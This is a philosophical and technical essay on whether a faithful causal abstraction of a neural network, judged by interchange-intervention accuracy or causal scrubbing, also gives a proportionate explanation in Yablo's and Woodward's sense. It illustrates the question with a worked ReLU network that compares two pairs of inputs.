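# Does a faithful causal abstraction of a neural network give an explanation at the right level of detail?

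## Causal abstraction and proportional causes

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Scientists have applied it to weather patterns, batteries and epidemics. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover readable algorithms from trained neural networks. Unusually, people who study a network already know, in one sense, every causal fact about it, because they can read each weight and activation and compute what would happen if any of these were different. But they lack a description that a person can follow. So they propose a high-level algorithm, which is a causal model with few variables, and test it by intervening on the network and the algorithm in matching ways and comparing the results. Agreement between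 the results is called fidelity.

Proportionality is an older idea from the philosophy of causation, where Stephen Yablo introduced it in 1992. Roughly, a cause should contain just enough detail to settle its effect.

Causal abstraction and proportionality are related because an algorithm offered as an explanation of a network is a claim about causes. Each variable in the algorithm represents an internal state that is supposed to make a difference to the output, described at some level of detail. A test of faithfulness checks whether the claim is correct, but it is much less clear that it also checks whether the level of detail is right.

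### Causal models and their grain

A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each. A mechanism is a function that determines a variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small circuit. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way. The output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂ and 0 otherwise, so C is 1 when the inputs match within both pairs or within neither.

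The circuit is a possible explanation of how a real task is done. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983 as a test of abstract thought, because it requires grasping a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons, among others, have not shown that they can.

We run a causal model by setting its inputs and computing the other variables from them. We can also intervene on a variable by overriding its mechanism and holding it at a chosen value, regardless of the values of its parents. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. If we hold B₂ at 1, C becomes 1, although the inputs have not changed. Such interventions distinguish causes from mere correlates, and a table of inputs and outputs does not include them.

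A neural network is a causal model too. Its units are the variables, and each unit's mechanism is a weighted sum of earlier units followed by a simple non-linear function. Anyone with the weights can intervene on it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

Variables can also record the same property in more or less detail. One could record an object's colour as a hue, in degrees from 0 to 360 around the colour wheel, or record only whether it is red. Merging the many hues into two values, red and not red, is called coarse-graining. Splitting red into shades such as scarlet and crimson is called refinement. Coarse-graining deliberately discards information, and whether the loss matters depends on the effect one wants to explain.

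### Yablo's pigeon

Yablo's pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. The target was scarlet, red and coloured. Which of these properties caused the peck?

Yablo's answer is that its being red did, and he supports it with two conditions, "enough" and "required". Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, states them compactly. She treats the target's being scarlet, its being red and its being coloured as three distinct events at the same place and time, which differ in how much it takes for them to occur. A crimson target would have been enough for the red event but not for the scarlet one. The conditions are then counterfactuals:

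- A cause is *enough* for its effect if, for every more specific event, the effect would still have occurred had the cause occurred without that more specific event.
- A cause is *required* for its effect if, for every less specific event, the effect would not have occurred had that less specific event occurred without the cause.

Red meets both conditions. It is enough, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been crimson or any other shade of red instead of scarlet. It is also required, because she would not have pecked if the target had been some other colour, such as blue. The blue target also shows that being coloured is not enough. Being scarlet is enough, since Sophie pecks at every scarlet target whatever its other properties, but it is not required, because the crimson target shows that it includes more detail than the effect depends on.

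Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, explains "required" as "nothing less would have done" and "enough" as "nothing more was needed". He applies these conditions to a problem about minds. A pain and the brain state that underlies it both look like causes of a wince, but the brain state might seem to be the only real cause. Yablo replies that the pain is the better proportioned cause if the wince would still have occurred had a different brain state realised the pain. The dispute over neural networks is much the same, with activations in place of brain states and an algorithm's variables in place of pains.

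Yablo thought that a disproportionate cause is not a cause at all, but many later writers have resisted this view. Socrates drank hemlock and died. Any lethal poison would have killed him, so his drinking hemlock was not required for his death, yet it seems absurd to deny that hemlock killed him. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober give a numerical example in which a function takes both 3 and 22 to 6. X = 3 was not required for Y = 6, since X = 22 would have given the same result, but "X = 3 caused Y = 6" does not seem false.

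*Proportionality* (2021), a blog post on James Woodward's book *Causation With A Human Face*, accepts this objection and keeps a weaker form of the idea, in which causal claims can be more or less proportional. A claim can fall short by asserting a dependence that does not exist or by omitting one that does. "She pecked because it was coloured" has the first fault, since she would ignore a blue target, and "she pecked because it was scarlet" has the second, since it leaves out the other reds. Ordinary standards for causal claims already rule out the first fault, so only the second is specific to proportionality.

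The weaker form is the useful one for interpretability, where researchers have to choose their variables. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* treats proportionality as one of several criteria for choosing variables, and restates the pigeon case in terms of hues. An intervention that makes the target red could produce any of a range of hues, but this ambiguity is harmless because each of those hues has the same effect on Sophie. A value has a *determinate effect* when every low-level state that realises it has the same effect. "Red" has a determinate effect here, but "coloured" does not, because Sophie responds differently to red than to other colours.

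### When an algorithm abstracts a network

To compare a neural network L with a high-level algorithm H, a researcher needs an alignment map, which specifies the internal states of L that count as each value of H's variables. In the simplest case, she builds the map in two steps. First, she sorts the network's units into non-overlapping cells, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover cell for units that correspond to no variable. Then, for each variable, she defines a function from the joint activations of the units in its cell to the variable's values. The function may be undefined for some activation patterns, but at least one pattern must map to each value.

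These cell-by-cell functions together translate a whole state of the network into a whole state of the algorithm. Call that translation τ. They also translate interventions: forcing a cell to certain activations counts as setting the matching variable to the matching value. Call that translation ω. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

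τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where Run(L, i) is the state that the network ends up in under the intervention i. There are two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. The definition demands that both routes always end in the same place. This is exact and allows no exceptions.

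Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging the values of a variable. They use Yablo's bird to discuss the third, and write that the grain of a model should guarantee that "cited causes can be proportional to their effects". The technical literature had therefore already made the link to proportionality. However, the remark is a comment on the definition, and the definition itself does not mention proportionality.

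In practice, researchers test only some of the conceivable interventions. The standard test uses *interchange interventions*, which need two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations in one cell. She then runs it on a base input while setting that cell to the recorded activations. She does the same in the algorithm with the matching variable and compares the two outputs. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the outputs agree.

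The same pairs of runs can supply most of the alignment map. Once the researcher has matched each cell to a variable, she can label each activation pattern with the value the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same pattern but need different labels, the alignment has failed before she performs any interchange.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these tests that come out right:

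IIA = Σᵢ P(i) · 1{ out(τ(Run(L, i))) = out(Run(H, ω(i))) }

Here "out" keeps only the output variables, and the term 1{…} equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. P is the intervention distribution, which specifies the interventions in the test and the weight given to each. If base and source are always the same input, the interventions have no effect, and IIA reduces to how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

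The formula compares outputs, whereas constructive abstraction compares every aligned variable. This makes no difference with a single layer of intermediate variables, as in the circuit above, provided the labels are consistent. In an algorithm with a longer chain of steps, an intermediate variable could take the wrong value without affecting the output, and IIA would not detect the error.

### A network that compares two pairs

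Geiger and colleagues give a network small enough to check by hand, with weights chosen so that the pair-matching circuit is a constructive abstraction of it. Trained networks rarely have such a neat structure, and researchers usually have to rotate the activations before this kind of grouping works.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

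h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Each pair needs two units, one for each sign of the difference, because a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number. If the members of the first pair are equal, the difference is 0 and (h₁, h₂) = (0, 0). If the inputs are 1 and 0, the activations are (1, 0), and if the inputs are 0 and 1, the activations are (0, 1). So the hidden units can realise "same" in one way and "different" in two.

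The alignment puts h₁ and h₂ in the cell for B₁, and h₃ and h₄ in the cell for B₂. The map for each cell checks whether its two activations are equal. If they are, the value is 1, "same", and otherwise it is 0, "different". The algorithm has no variable for the second hidden layer, so those units go into the leftover cell. They compute

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

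g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

and the output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

An output of 0 means that the pairs match, and a positive output means that they do not.

Everything after the first hidden layer depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum. The sum is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so later layers contain no information about the direction of the difference.

| h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | (g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄) | y | Result |
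|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | match |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no match |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no match |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | match |

The last-layer weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and the last row shows why two of them are negative. When both pairs differ, g₁ and g₂ are both 0, the two negative terms add up to −1.98, and ReLU turns that into 0. If those two weights were positive, the output would be 1.98 and the network would get this case wrong. If they were −1, the output would be exactly 0 when only one pair is unequal, and the network would get those cases wrong. The larger version that Geiger and colleagues built in *Causal Abstraction* has the same two subtractions, with 1 − ε in place of 0.99.

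An interchange intervention on this network could use (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base input and (0, 0, 0, 1) as the source input. In the base input, the values in the first pair differ and those in the second are the same, so the pairs do not match. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output is 0.01. In the source input, the values in the first pair are the same and those in the second differ, so again the pairs do not match. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is also 0.01.

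Putting the second pair's activations from the source, (0, 1), into the base run changes the first hidden layer to (1, 0, 0, 1). Both sums are now 1, the second layer is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is ReLU(−1.98) = 0, so the network's answer is now "match". In the algorithm, B₁ keeps its base value of 0 and B₂ takes its source value of 0. The two are equal, so C = 1 and the algorithm's answer is also "match".

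The example is a fairly demanding test because neither the base nor the source produces "match" on its own, so the network could not have passed by repeating its answer to either. The result would have been the same with (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source, where the second pair differs in the other direction and the transplanted activations are (1, 0).

Finding the IIA requires no further runs. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for an interchange on either cell, and 4,096 for interchanges on both cells from separate sources. Each combination puts the network into one of the four cases in the table, and in all four the network's output is what the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%. The version with shapes as inputs has 81 inputs and over half a million double interchanges, so the researchers used code to confirm that the network and algorithm agree.

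A perfect score is significant even for a toy network, because IIA can detect a mistaken alignment that input-output accuracy cannot. Suppose someone had the cells the wrong way round and took h₁ and h₂ to realise B₂. The network and the algorithm would still give the same answer on all 16 inputs. But take the base (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source (0, 0, 1, 1), and interchange the supposed B₂. The second pair is "same" in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay "no match". In the network, the interchange removes the difference in the first pair, and the answer becomes "match". Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the two would agree exactly half the time, which is chance level.

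As Geiger and colleagues explain, constructive abstraction concerns only interventions that stay within what the network actually does on its inputs, so the score doesn't cover other interventions. For example, no input produces the activations (1, 1) in the first pair's units, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. If an experimenter forced the units to these values, the rule for B₁ would classify the pair as "same" because the activations are equal, but their sum would be 2. With a second pair whose members are equal, the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, "no match", where the algorithm predicts "match". This mismatch does not count against the abstraction, because the definition excludes the intervention that produces it.

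Within those bounds, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are related to "different" much as scarlet and crimson are related to red. The later layers respond to both states in the same way, as Sophie does to both shades, so "different" has a determinate effect on the output. The circuit merges the two states into one value, but one could also write an algorithm that keeps them separate. Does an IIA of 100% show that the two-valued variables are the right ones for explaining this network, or only that they are not wrong?

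## The view that a perfectly faithful abstraction is already proportionate

One answer is that a perfectly faithful abstraction is already proportionate. If an algorithm matches the network under every relevant intervention, then the details it leaves out make no difference to the output, which is all that proportionality requires. The best case for this view comes from James Woodward's later work on explanation. Woodward was writing about physics and psychology, but some interpretability researchers also use his theory of causation, which defines causes by what would happen under interventions. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use it to argue that researchers must manipulate a network's activations to learn what those activations do. Decoding a feature from the activations shows only that they carry information about it, which the network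 may never use.

### Woodward's condition

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, begins with a weak test for causation, on which X causes Y if at least one intervention on X would change Y. "The scarlet colour caused the peck" passes, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped Sophie pecking. Woodward therefore counts the claim as true. He says a causal claim has the fault of *falsity* if it asserts a dependency that is absent, and of *omission* if it leaves out one that is present. The scarlet claim has only the fault of omission, because it leaves out how Sophie responds to other reds.

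Woodward's proportionality condition, (P*), builds on this distinction. When several causal claims about the same effect E use different variables and pass the weak test, we should prefer, other things being equal, those that "more fully represent or exhibit those patterns of dependence that hold" for E. So proportionality comes in degrees, and we can assess it only after fixing the effect.

(P*) replaces a condition that Woodward proposed in 2010, which also required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. That requirement counts against any variable with needless distinctions. Shapiro and Sober's numerical example convinced Woodward that the requirement was a mistake, because a function can have the same output for two inputs and still describe a dependence accurately and in full.

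Woodward accepts that we could explain the pigeon Sophie's pecking with a variable that has a separate value for every shade in the spectrum, plus a rule listing the shades at which she pecks. He grants that this explanation satisfies (P*) just as well as "red" does, and objects only that it is less economical. This is the *permissive reading* of proportionality, which allows the coarse variable but does not require it. The *strict reading* requires the coarsest variable that is adequate.

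An example in Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* makes the permissive reading easier to accept. A 32-pound picture falls from a hook that can hold up to 20 pounds. We could explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, or by giving its exact weight and adding the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. The exact weight is more than anyone needs, but the rule shows which differences in weight matter. In a reply to Hitchcock, Woodward agrees that the two explanations capture the dependence equally well.

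High-level algorithms always have this two-part form, since a causal model contains both values and mechanisms. In the pair-matching circuit, one could give B₁ three values ("same", "first larger" and "second larger"), with a mechanism for C that treats the last two alike. This three-valued circuit would also have an IIA of 100%. That is a problem for IIA on the strict reading, because the score fails to identify the better variable, but not on the permissive reading, on which neither variable is better.

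### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's licence for coarse variables has a condition attached. Let X stand for some high-level variables and Y for some low-level ones. Y is *conditionally irrelevant* to E, given X, if

- interventions on X can change E, and so can interventions on Y, but
- once an intervention has fixed X, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with the value of X changes E.

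A gas comes close to meeting this condition. The positions and velocities of its molecules affect its pressure, but once we fix the temperature and volume, it hardly matters which compatible arrangement the molecules are in. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, uses the same idea to explain how ecologists can ignore quantum mechanics although it governs every animal they study. The low-level facts are relevant, but they matter much less once the high-level facts are fixed.

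Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger property than multiple realisability, which requires only that more than one low-level state can realise a value. Conditional irrelevance requires every value of X to have a determinate effect. "Coloured" has many realisations but fails this requirement, because it has no determinate effect on Sophie.

Woodward concludes that the high-level explanation is *no worse* than the low-level one when the right irrelevance relations hold. He is answering Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, who asked whether high-level explanations would be superior even for someone with a complete physics and unlimited powers of calculation. Woodward thinks we have no reliable intuitions about such a person. He asks instead what the world must be like for high-level explanations to succeed at all, and answers that these irrelevance relations must hold. They are facts about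 the system and don't depend on our wish for a simple explanation.

List and Menzies take a stronger position in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. They hold that F makes a difference to G if G is present in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, and absent in every one where F is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. A dose of *at least* 150 mg made the difference. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked, and "more than 50 mg" is not specific enough, because 100 mg would have failed.

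They call a high-level causal relation *realisation-insensitive* if the effect would still occur under some small change in how the cause is realised. They argue that in such cases the high-level property is a cause and its low-level realiser is not. A monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit causes the reach, but the particular pattern of neural firing that realises it does not, since a slightly different pattern would have realised the same intention and led to the same movement. In the pair-matching network, "different" would then be a cause of the answer, and the activations (1, 0) would not.

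Woodward rejects this last step, and the network example gives some reason to agree with him. List and Menzies's verdict depends on which alternatives count as most similar to the actual case. Suppose the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and we measure similarity by how many inputs have to change. The nearest alternatives are 0, 0 and 1, 1, which both make the pair "same". The other realisation of "different", 0, 1, is further away because both inputs have to change. By this measure the specific activations do make a difference, so they count as a cause. Conditional irrelevance doesn't depend on a similarity measure, because it covers every realisation of a value, and in a network we can produce them all.

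### What a swap tests

An interchange intervention can test for conditional irrelevance, but only with the right kind of swap. In the base input (1, 0, 1, 0), for example, the values differ in both pairs, so the answer is "match", and the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0).

1. Choose a source whose first pair is 0, 1, and transplant its activations for that pair. The layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). B₁ was "different" and still is, so the algorithm predicts no change. The sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are still 1, and the network's answer is still "match". We have held the high-level value fixed and varied its realisation, which is a test of conditional irrelevance.
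2. Choose a source whose first pair is 1, 1 instead. The transplanted activations are (0, 0), so B₁ changes to "same" and the algorithm predicts "no match". The sums are now 0 and 1, the output is 0.01, and the network's answer is also "no match". We have changed the high-level value and seen the effect change with it, which is a test of difference-making.
3. Choose a source whose first pair is 1, 0, as in the base. The transplanted activations are the ones already there, so the run only repeats the network's ordinary answer.

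With random binary inputs, the first pair's activations are (0, 0) half the time, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each a quarter of the time. A swap therefore exchanges the two realisations of "different" with probability 2 × ¼ × ¼ = ⅛. The 256 combinations of base and source divide up as follows.

| Effect of the swap on the first pair | Combinations | Share | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the high-level value | 128 | 1/2 | Difference-making |
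| Exchanges the realisations of "different" | 32 | 1/8 | Conditional irrelevance |
| Changes nothing | 96 | 3/8 | The ordinary answer |

The swaps that change the value indirectly test whether the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is irrelevant. Some turn "same" into (1, 0) and others turn it into (0, 1), and the algorithm predicts the same answer for both. But these swaps can miss a failure that only exchanging (1, 0) and (0, 1) directly would reveal.

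Suppose the network also has a detector that reads x₁ and x₂ directly, checks which is larger, and forces the answer "no match" if h₁ and h₂ record the opposite order. On ordinary inputs, h₁ and h₂ never conflict with the detector's comparison, so the network still gets all 16 right. It also gets every swap that changes the high-level value right, because either the inputs are equal or the transplanted activations are, so the two can't have opposite orders. Only the 32 exchanges trigger the detector. In half of them the second pair also differs, so the correct answer is "match", but the network answers "no match".

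IIA for this cell is then 240 out of 256, or about 94%, even though half of the direct tests of conditional irrelevance have failed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, and on that scale the failure looks minor. Someone who ran only 20 random swaps would have a better than one in four chance of seeing no failures. A 100% score over all the combinations rules the detector out, but a high score, or a perfect score on a small sample, may rest on very few tests of realisation-insensitivity, depending on which inputs the researcher samples. Reporting the success rate for exchanges separately would make the problem visible.

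### Resampling within a value

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. If two inputs agree on the value of a high-level variable, replacing the matching activations on one input with those from the other should not harm the network's performance.

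The procedure starts from a reference input and works backwards from the output. For each part of the network that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives the matching high-level variable the same value as the reference input does. It then computes that part's activation on the new input, resampling the earlier parts by the same rule. For parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis, it takes activations from any input. It repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's.

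If the reference input to the pair-matching circuit has a first pair of 1, 0, scrubbing can take the replacement for B₁ from any input whose first two values differ from each other, and half the time those values will be 0, 1. So a quarter of all replacements exchange the two realisations, twice the share under random swaps. Scrubbing therefore tests conditional irrelevance more heavily than IIA does. But no replacement changes the value of B₁, so scrubbing never checks what happens when the variable takes a different value. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, show that each of the methods they compare accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

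Scrubbing is a harder test for coarser hypotheses because they permit more replacements. The three-valued version of B₁ permits only replacements with the same direction of difference, which leave the activations unchanged. A variable with a separate value for every input permits no replacement except the original, so it cannot fail. The two-valued B₁ also permits replacements with the opposite direction of difference and still passes, which is some evidence for it that the finer versions cannot get from this test. This is much weaker than a penalty for detail, because the finer versions also pass.

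Redwood tested such replacements on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had identified heads (components that move information between positions in the string) that seemed to check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal, and another that seemed to check the nesting. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. Performance was 88% and 84% under their two partial hypotheses, and 72% under the full hypothesis, which permits more replacements.

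They also studied induction, in which a language model detects repeated text and predicts that it will continue as before. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. Adding several extra pathways for information raised this to 86%.

Woodward allows for results short of 100%. He concedes that complete irrelevance may be uncommon, and he accepts "almost" irrelevance, where the exceptions are rare or lie outside the normal range. In a gas, the exceptional arrangements of molecules have probability zero. A shortfall of 28% is hard to describe as rare or abnormal exceptions, although it may only mean that the researchers had not found the right variables. In later comments on the post, one of the researchers admitted no longer knowing what the percentages meant, and one wrote that the team had given up interpretability within months, partly because of these results.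 The view that fidelity suffices for proportionality applies only to perfect fidelity, which may be rare outside toy examples.

### Falsity, omission and the chosen effect

Woodward's own distinction is a problem for the view even where fidelity is perfect. IIA counts wrong predictions, so it detects false claims well. An algorithm that includes a dependency the network lacks will predict changes that do not occur, as happened when the two cells of the pair-matching network were swapped.

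A false explanation can still match the network under intervention if the alignment map is free to combine directions in the network's activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The researchers add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. An alignment map can combine this neuron's direction with the one that controls the verb's number. Swaps along the combined direction then make it look as though the model uses "man" or "woman" to choose between "is" and "are". The researchers conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

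Omission is harder to detect with IIA, although the standard example of it would lower the score. A version of B₁ with the values "first larger" and "not first larger" corresponds to sorting targets into scarlet and not scarlet. The second value covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have opposite effects on the answer, but the algorithm has to make the same prediction for both. The most accurate option is to treat them as "same", which is wrong whenever the transplanted activations are (0, 1) and gives an IIA of 75%. The verbal claim "being scarlet caused the peck" is true but incomplete, because Woodward's weak test requires only one intervention that works. An algorithm has to be right about every intervention, so this kind of omission makes it false and lowers its IIA, which supports the view.

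Other omissions don't lower IIA. Suppose we delete B₂ from the circuit and compute C directly from B₁, A₃ and A₄. Every prediction is still correct and IIA is still 100%. But the network's answer also depends on h₃ and h₄, and we could reverse it by changing them. The algorithm no longer has a variable for those units, so no swap changes them. If we delete B₁ as well, there is nothing left to swap, and the algorithm passes if it gives the right answers.

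Woodward would call a missing B₂ an omitted variable, and he reserves "proportionality" for variables with the wrong level of detail. But he admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary, since in both cases the explanation fails to represent a dependency. Critics have also constructed variables that leave out some possible values, such as one that can only be scarlet or cyan, and variables that lump unrelated causes together.

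A defender of the view can reply that what counts as an omission always depends on the chosen effect. (P*) applies only once someone has fixed E, and Woodward thinks that any theory of explanation will depend on our interests to this extent. If E is the answer "match" or "no match", the two-valued B₁ omits nothing relevant to E when it leaves out which input is larger. If the network had a second output that gave the larger input, B₁ would omit something relevant to that output, but only because we had changed the effect to be explained.

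This reply succeeds for the direction of the difference. It is weaker for the missing B₂, because the effect being explained is still the same answer, and that answer does depend on h₃ and h₄. The defender could say that A₃ and A₄ already represent the second pair's contribution, so the algorithm has lost an intermediate step rather than a cause. That is fair if we only want to know which inputs matter, but interpretability researchers usually want to know what happens between input and output. They therefore have to decide which internal states the explanation must cover before they can learn much about omission from a perfect score.

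Woodward's argument is also difficult to carry over to neural networks because he applies (P*) only to explanations that someone can actually produce. This lets him set aside the quark-by-quark theory of a bulldozer, but anyone with a network's weights already has its low-level explanation. Woodward says that an explanation can count as produced even if no human can follow it, so the complete network seems to qualify, and it is perfectly faithful to itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly observes that each circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". Millière and Buckner think that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of what it does in a particular context. (P*) cannot account for this, since it ranks the full list of weights equally with the two-variable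 circuit.

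## The view that perfect fidelity is only half of proportionality

One possible reason a complete list of weights could be perfectly faithful but not proportionate is that proportionality has two requirements and fidelity meets only one. Fang and Zhang define both precisely in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*.

They first define refinement for whole variables. X′ refines X if every value of X′ necessitates some value of X, and every value of X has at least one value of X′ that necessitates it. A variable with the values "scarlet", "other red" and "not red", for example, refines one with the values "red" and "not red". Their main definitions are then:

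- X is *enough* for Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y.
- X is a *proportional cause-variable* for Y if X is enough for Y and no proper coarse-graining of X is enough for Y. (A proper coarse-graining is any except X itself.)

The variable "red or not red" is proportional to Sophie's pecking. The three-valued variable is also enough, but it is not proportional, because merging its values "scarlet" and "other red" leaves a variable that is still enough. This is the strict reading of proportionality, although Fang and Zhang allow other virtues to outweigh it.

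### Grouping states by their effects

The definition generalises a method from machine learning called causal feature learning. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, wanted to identify the feature of an image that causes some behaviour when the raw data are only pixels. They put two images i and j in the same class exactly when

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

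Here T is the behaviour, and man(I = i) means setting the pixels to image i while changing nothing else. The "visual cause" is a variable with one value for each class, so each value covers all and only the images that have the same effect. If a value covered only some of those images, the variable could make needless distinctions, and if it also covered others, it might not have a determinate effect.

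In Chalupka and colleagues' running example, two hidden coin tosses affect what an image contains. One coin adds a vertical bar and separately makes the behaviour more likely. The other adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour, but painting a vertical bar into an image doesn't affect it. Someone who only observes the images will therefore sort them into observational classes by both kinds of bar, while someone who manipulates them will sort them into causal classes by horizontal bars alone. They prove that, except in rare cases, merging observational classes gives the causal ones, so an experimenter needs to try only one image from each observational class.

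Networks are easier because a researcher can set the activations directly and there are no hidden coins. Two activation patterns in a cell belong together if setting the cell to either one gives the same output, whatever the other cells contain. In the pair-matching network, this rule groups (1, 0) with (0, 1), separate from (0, 0), which gives the two-valued B₁.

Grouping patterns by resemblance would produce the wrong groups here. The distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is √2, while each is 1 away from (0, 0), so the two patterns with the same effect are the least alike. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), which extends the method to group effects as well as causes, describes a similar case in a simulation with 10,000 images, where clustering the effect data by themselves would have cut each true class in half.

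### Why refinement does not lower fidelity

X is a *determinate cause* of Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y and at least two values have different effects. Fang and Zhang prove that every refinement of a determinate cause is also a determinate cause.

1. Take any value x′ of the refinement X′. It necessitates some value x of X, so every low-level state that realises x′ also realises x. All the states that realise x have the same effect, so all those that realise x′ do too.
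2. X has two values with different effects. Each has a value of X′ that necessitates it, and by step 1 those two values of X′ have the same effects as the values they refine. So X′ also has two values with different effects.

The same reasoning applies to IIA. Suppose an algorithm has an IIA of 100%, and we split one value of a variable into two values that both play the old value's role in later mechanisms. The algorithm still makes the same predictions, so its IIA is still 100%, and fidelity alone gives us no reason to prefer the coarser variable.

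However, merging can destroy a determinate effect, which lowers fidelity. Geiger and colleagues illustrate merging on a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. After they drop a unit that adds the inputs, two units remain, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is half the sum of these units and the inputs. They then merge the two units into one variable that records only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the algorithm outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if it isn't.

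This is right on every ordinary input, but it can fail under a swap. Suppose the base input is (3, 1) and the source input is (0, 5). The source activations are 0 and 5, so the network outputs ½(0 + 5 + 3 + 1) = 4.5, while the algorithm outputs x₂, which is 1. The network's output depends on the size of the difference, so "x₂ is larger" does not have a determinate effect. Swaps can therefore show that a variable is too coarse, but not that it is too fine.

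The theorem needs a caveat when we apply it to algorithms, because it concerns a variable that an experimenter sets directly. A middle variable in an algorithm also has parents, and its mechanism must be able to compute the finer value from theirs. Suppose the pair-matching algorithm has one input variable per pair, which counts how many of the pair's members are 1. The mechanism can compute the two-valued B₁ from this count, since the pair is "same" if the count is 0 or 2 and "different" if it is 1. It cannot compute the three-valued version, because a count of 1 does not determine which member is larger.

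An arbitrary rule, such as always writing "first larger" when the count is 1, would keep every output correct and leave IIA at 100%. But B₁ would have the wrong value whenever the activations were (0, 1), so the algorithm would no longer be a constructive abstraction. To refine B₁ properly, we would also have to refine the input variable. This is always possible in principle, because the network computes every activation from its full inputs.

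### Four faithful descriptions of one network

The pair-matching network has at least four descriptions with an IIA of 100%.

| Description | Inner variables | Combinations of their values that occur on ordinary inputs | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 8 units | 9 | 100% |
| Three-valued pair variables | 2 | 9 | 100% |
| Two-valued pair variables | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| One-step input-output table | None | None | 100%, from ordinary runs only |

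The network itself is one extreme, and a table that lists the answer for each of the 16 inputs is the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the trade-off between these extremes. A model can have a single variable whose mechanism contains the whole computation, or a variable for every neuron, perhaps a billion, with very simple mechanisms.

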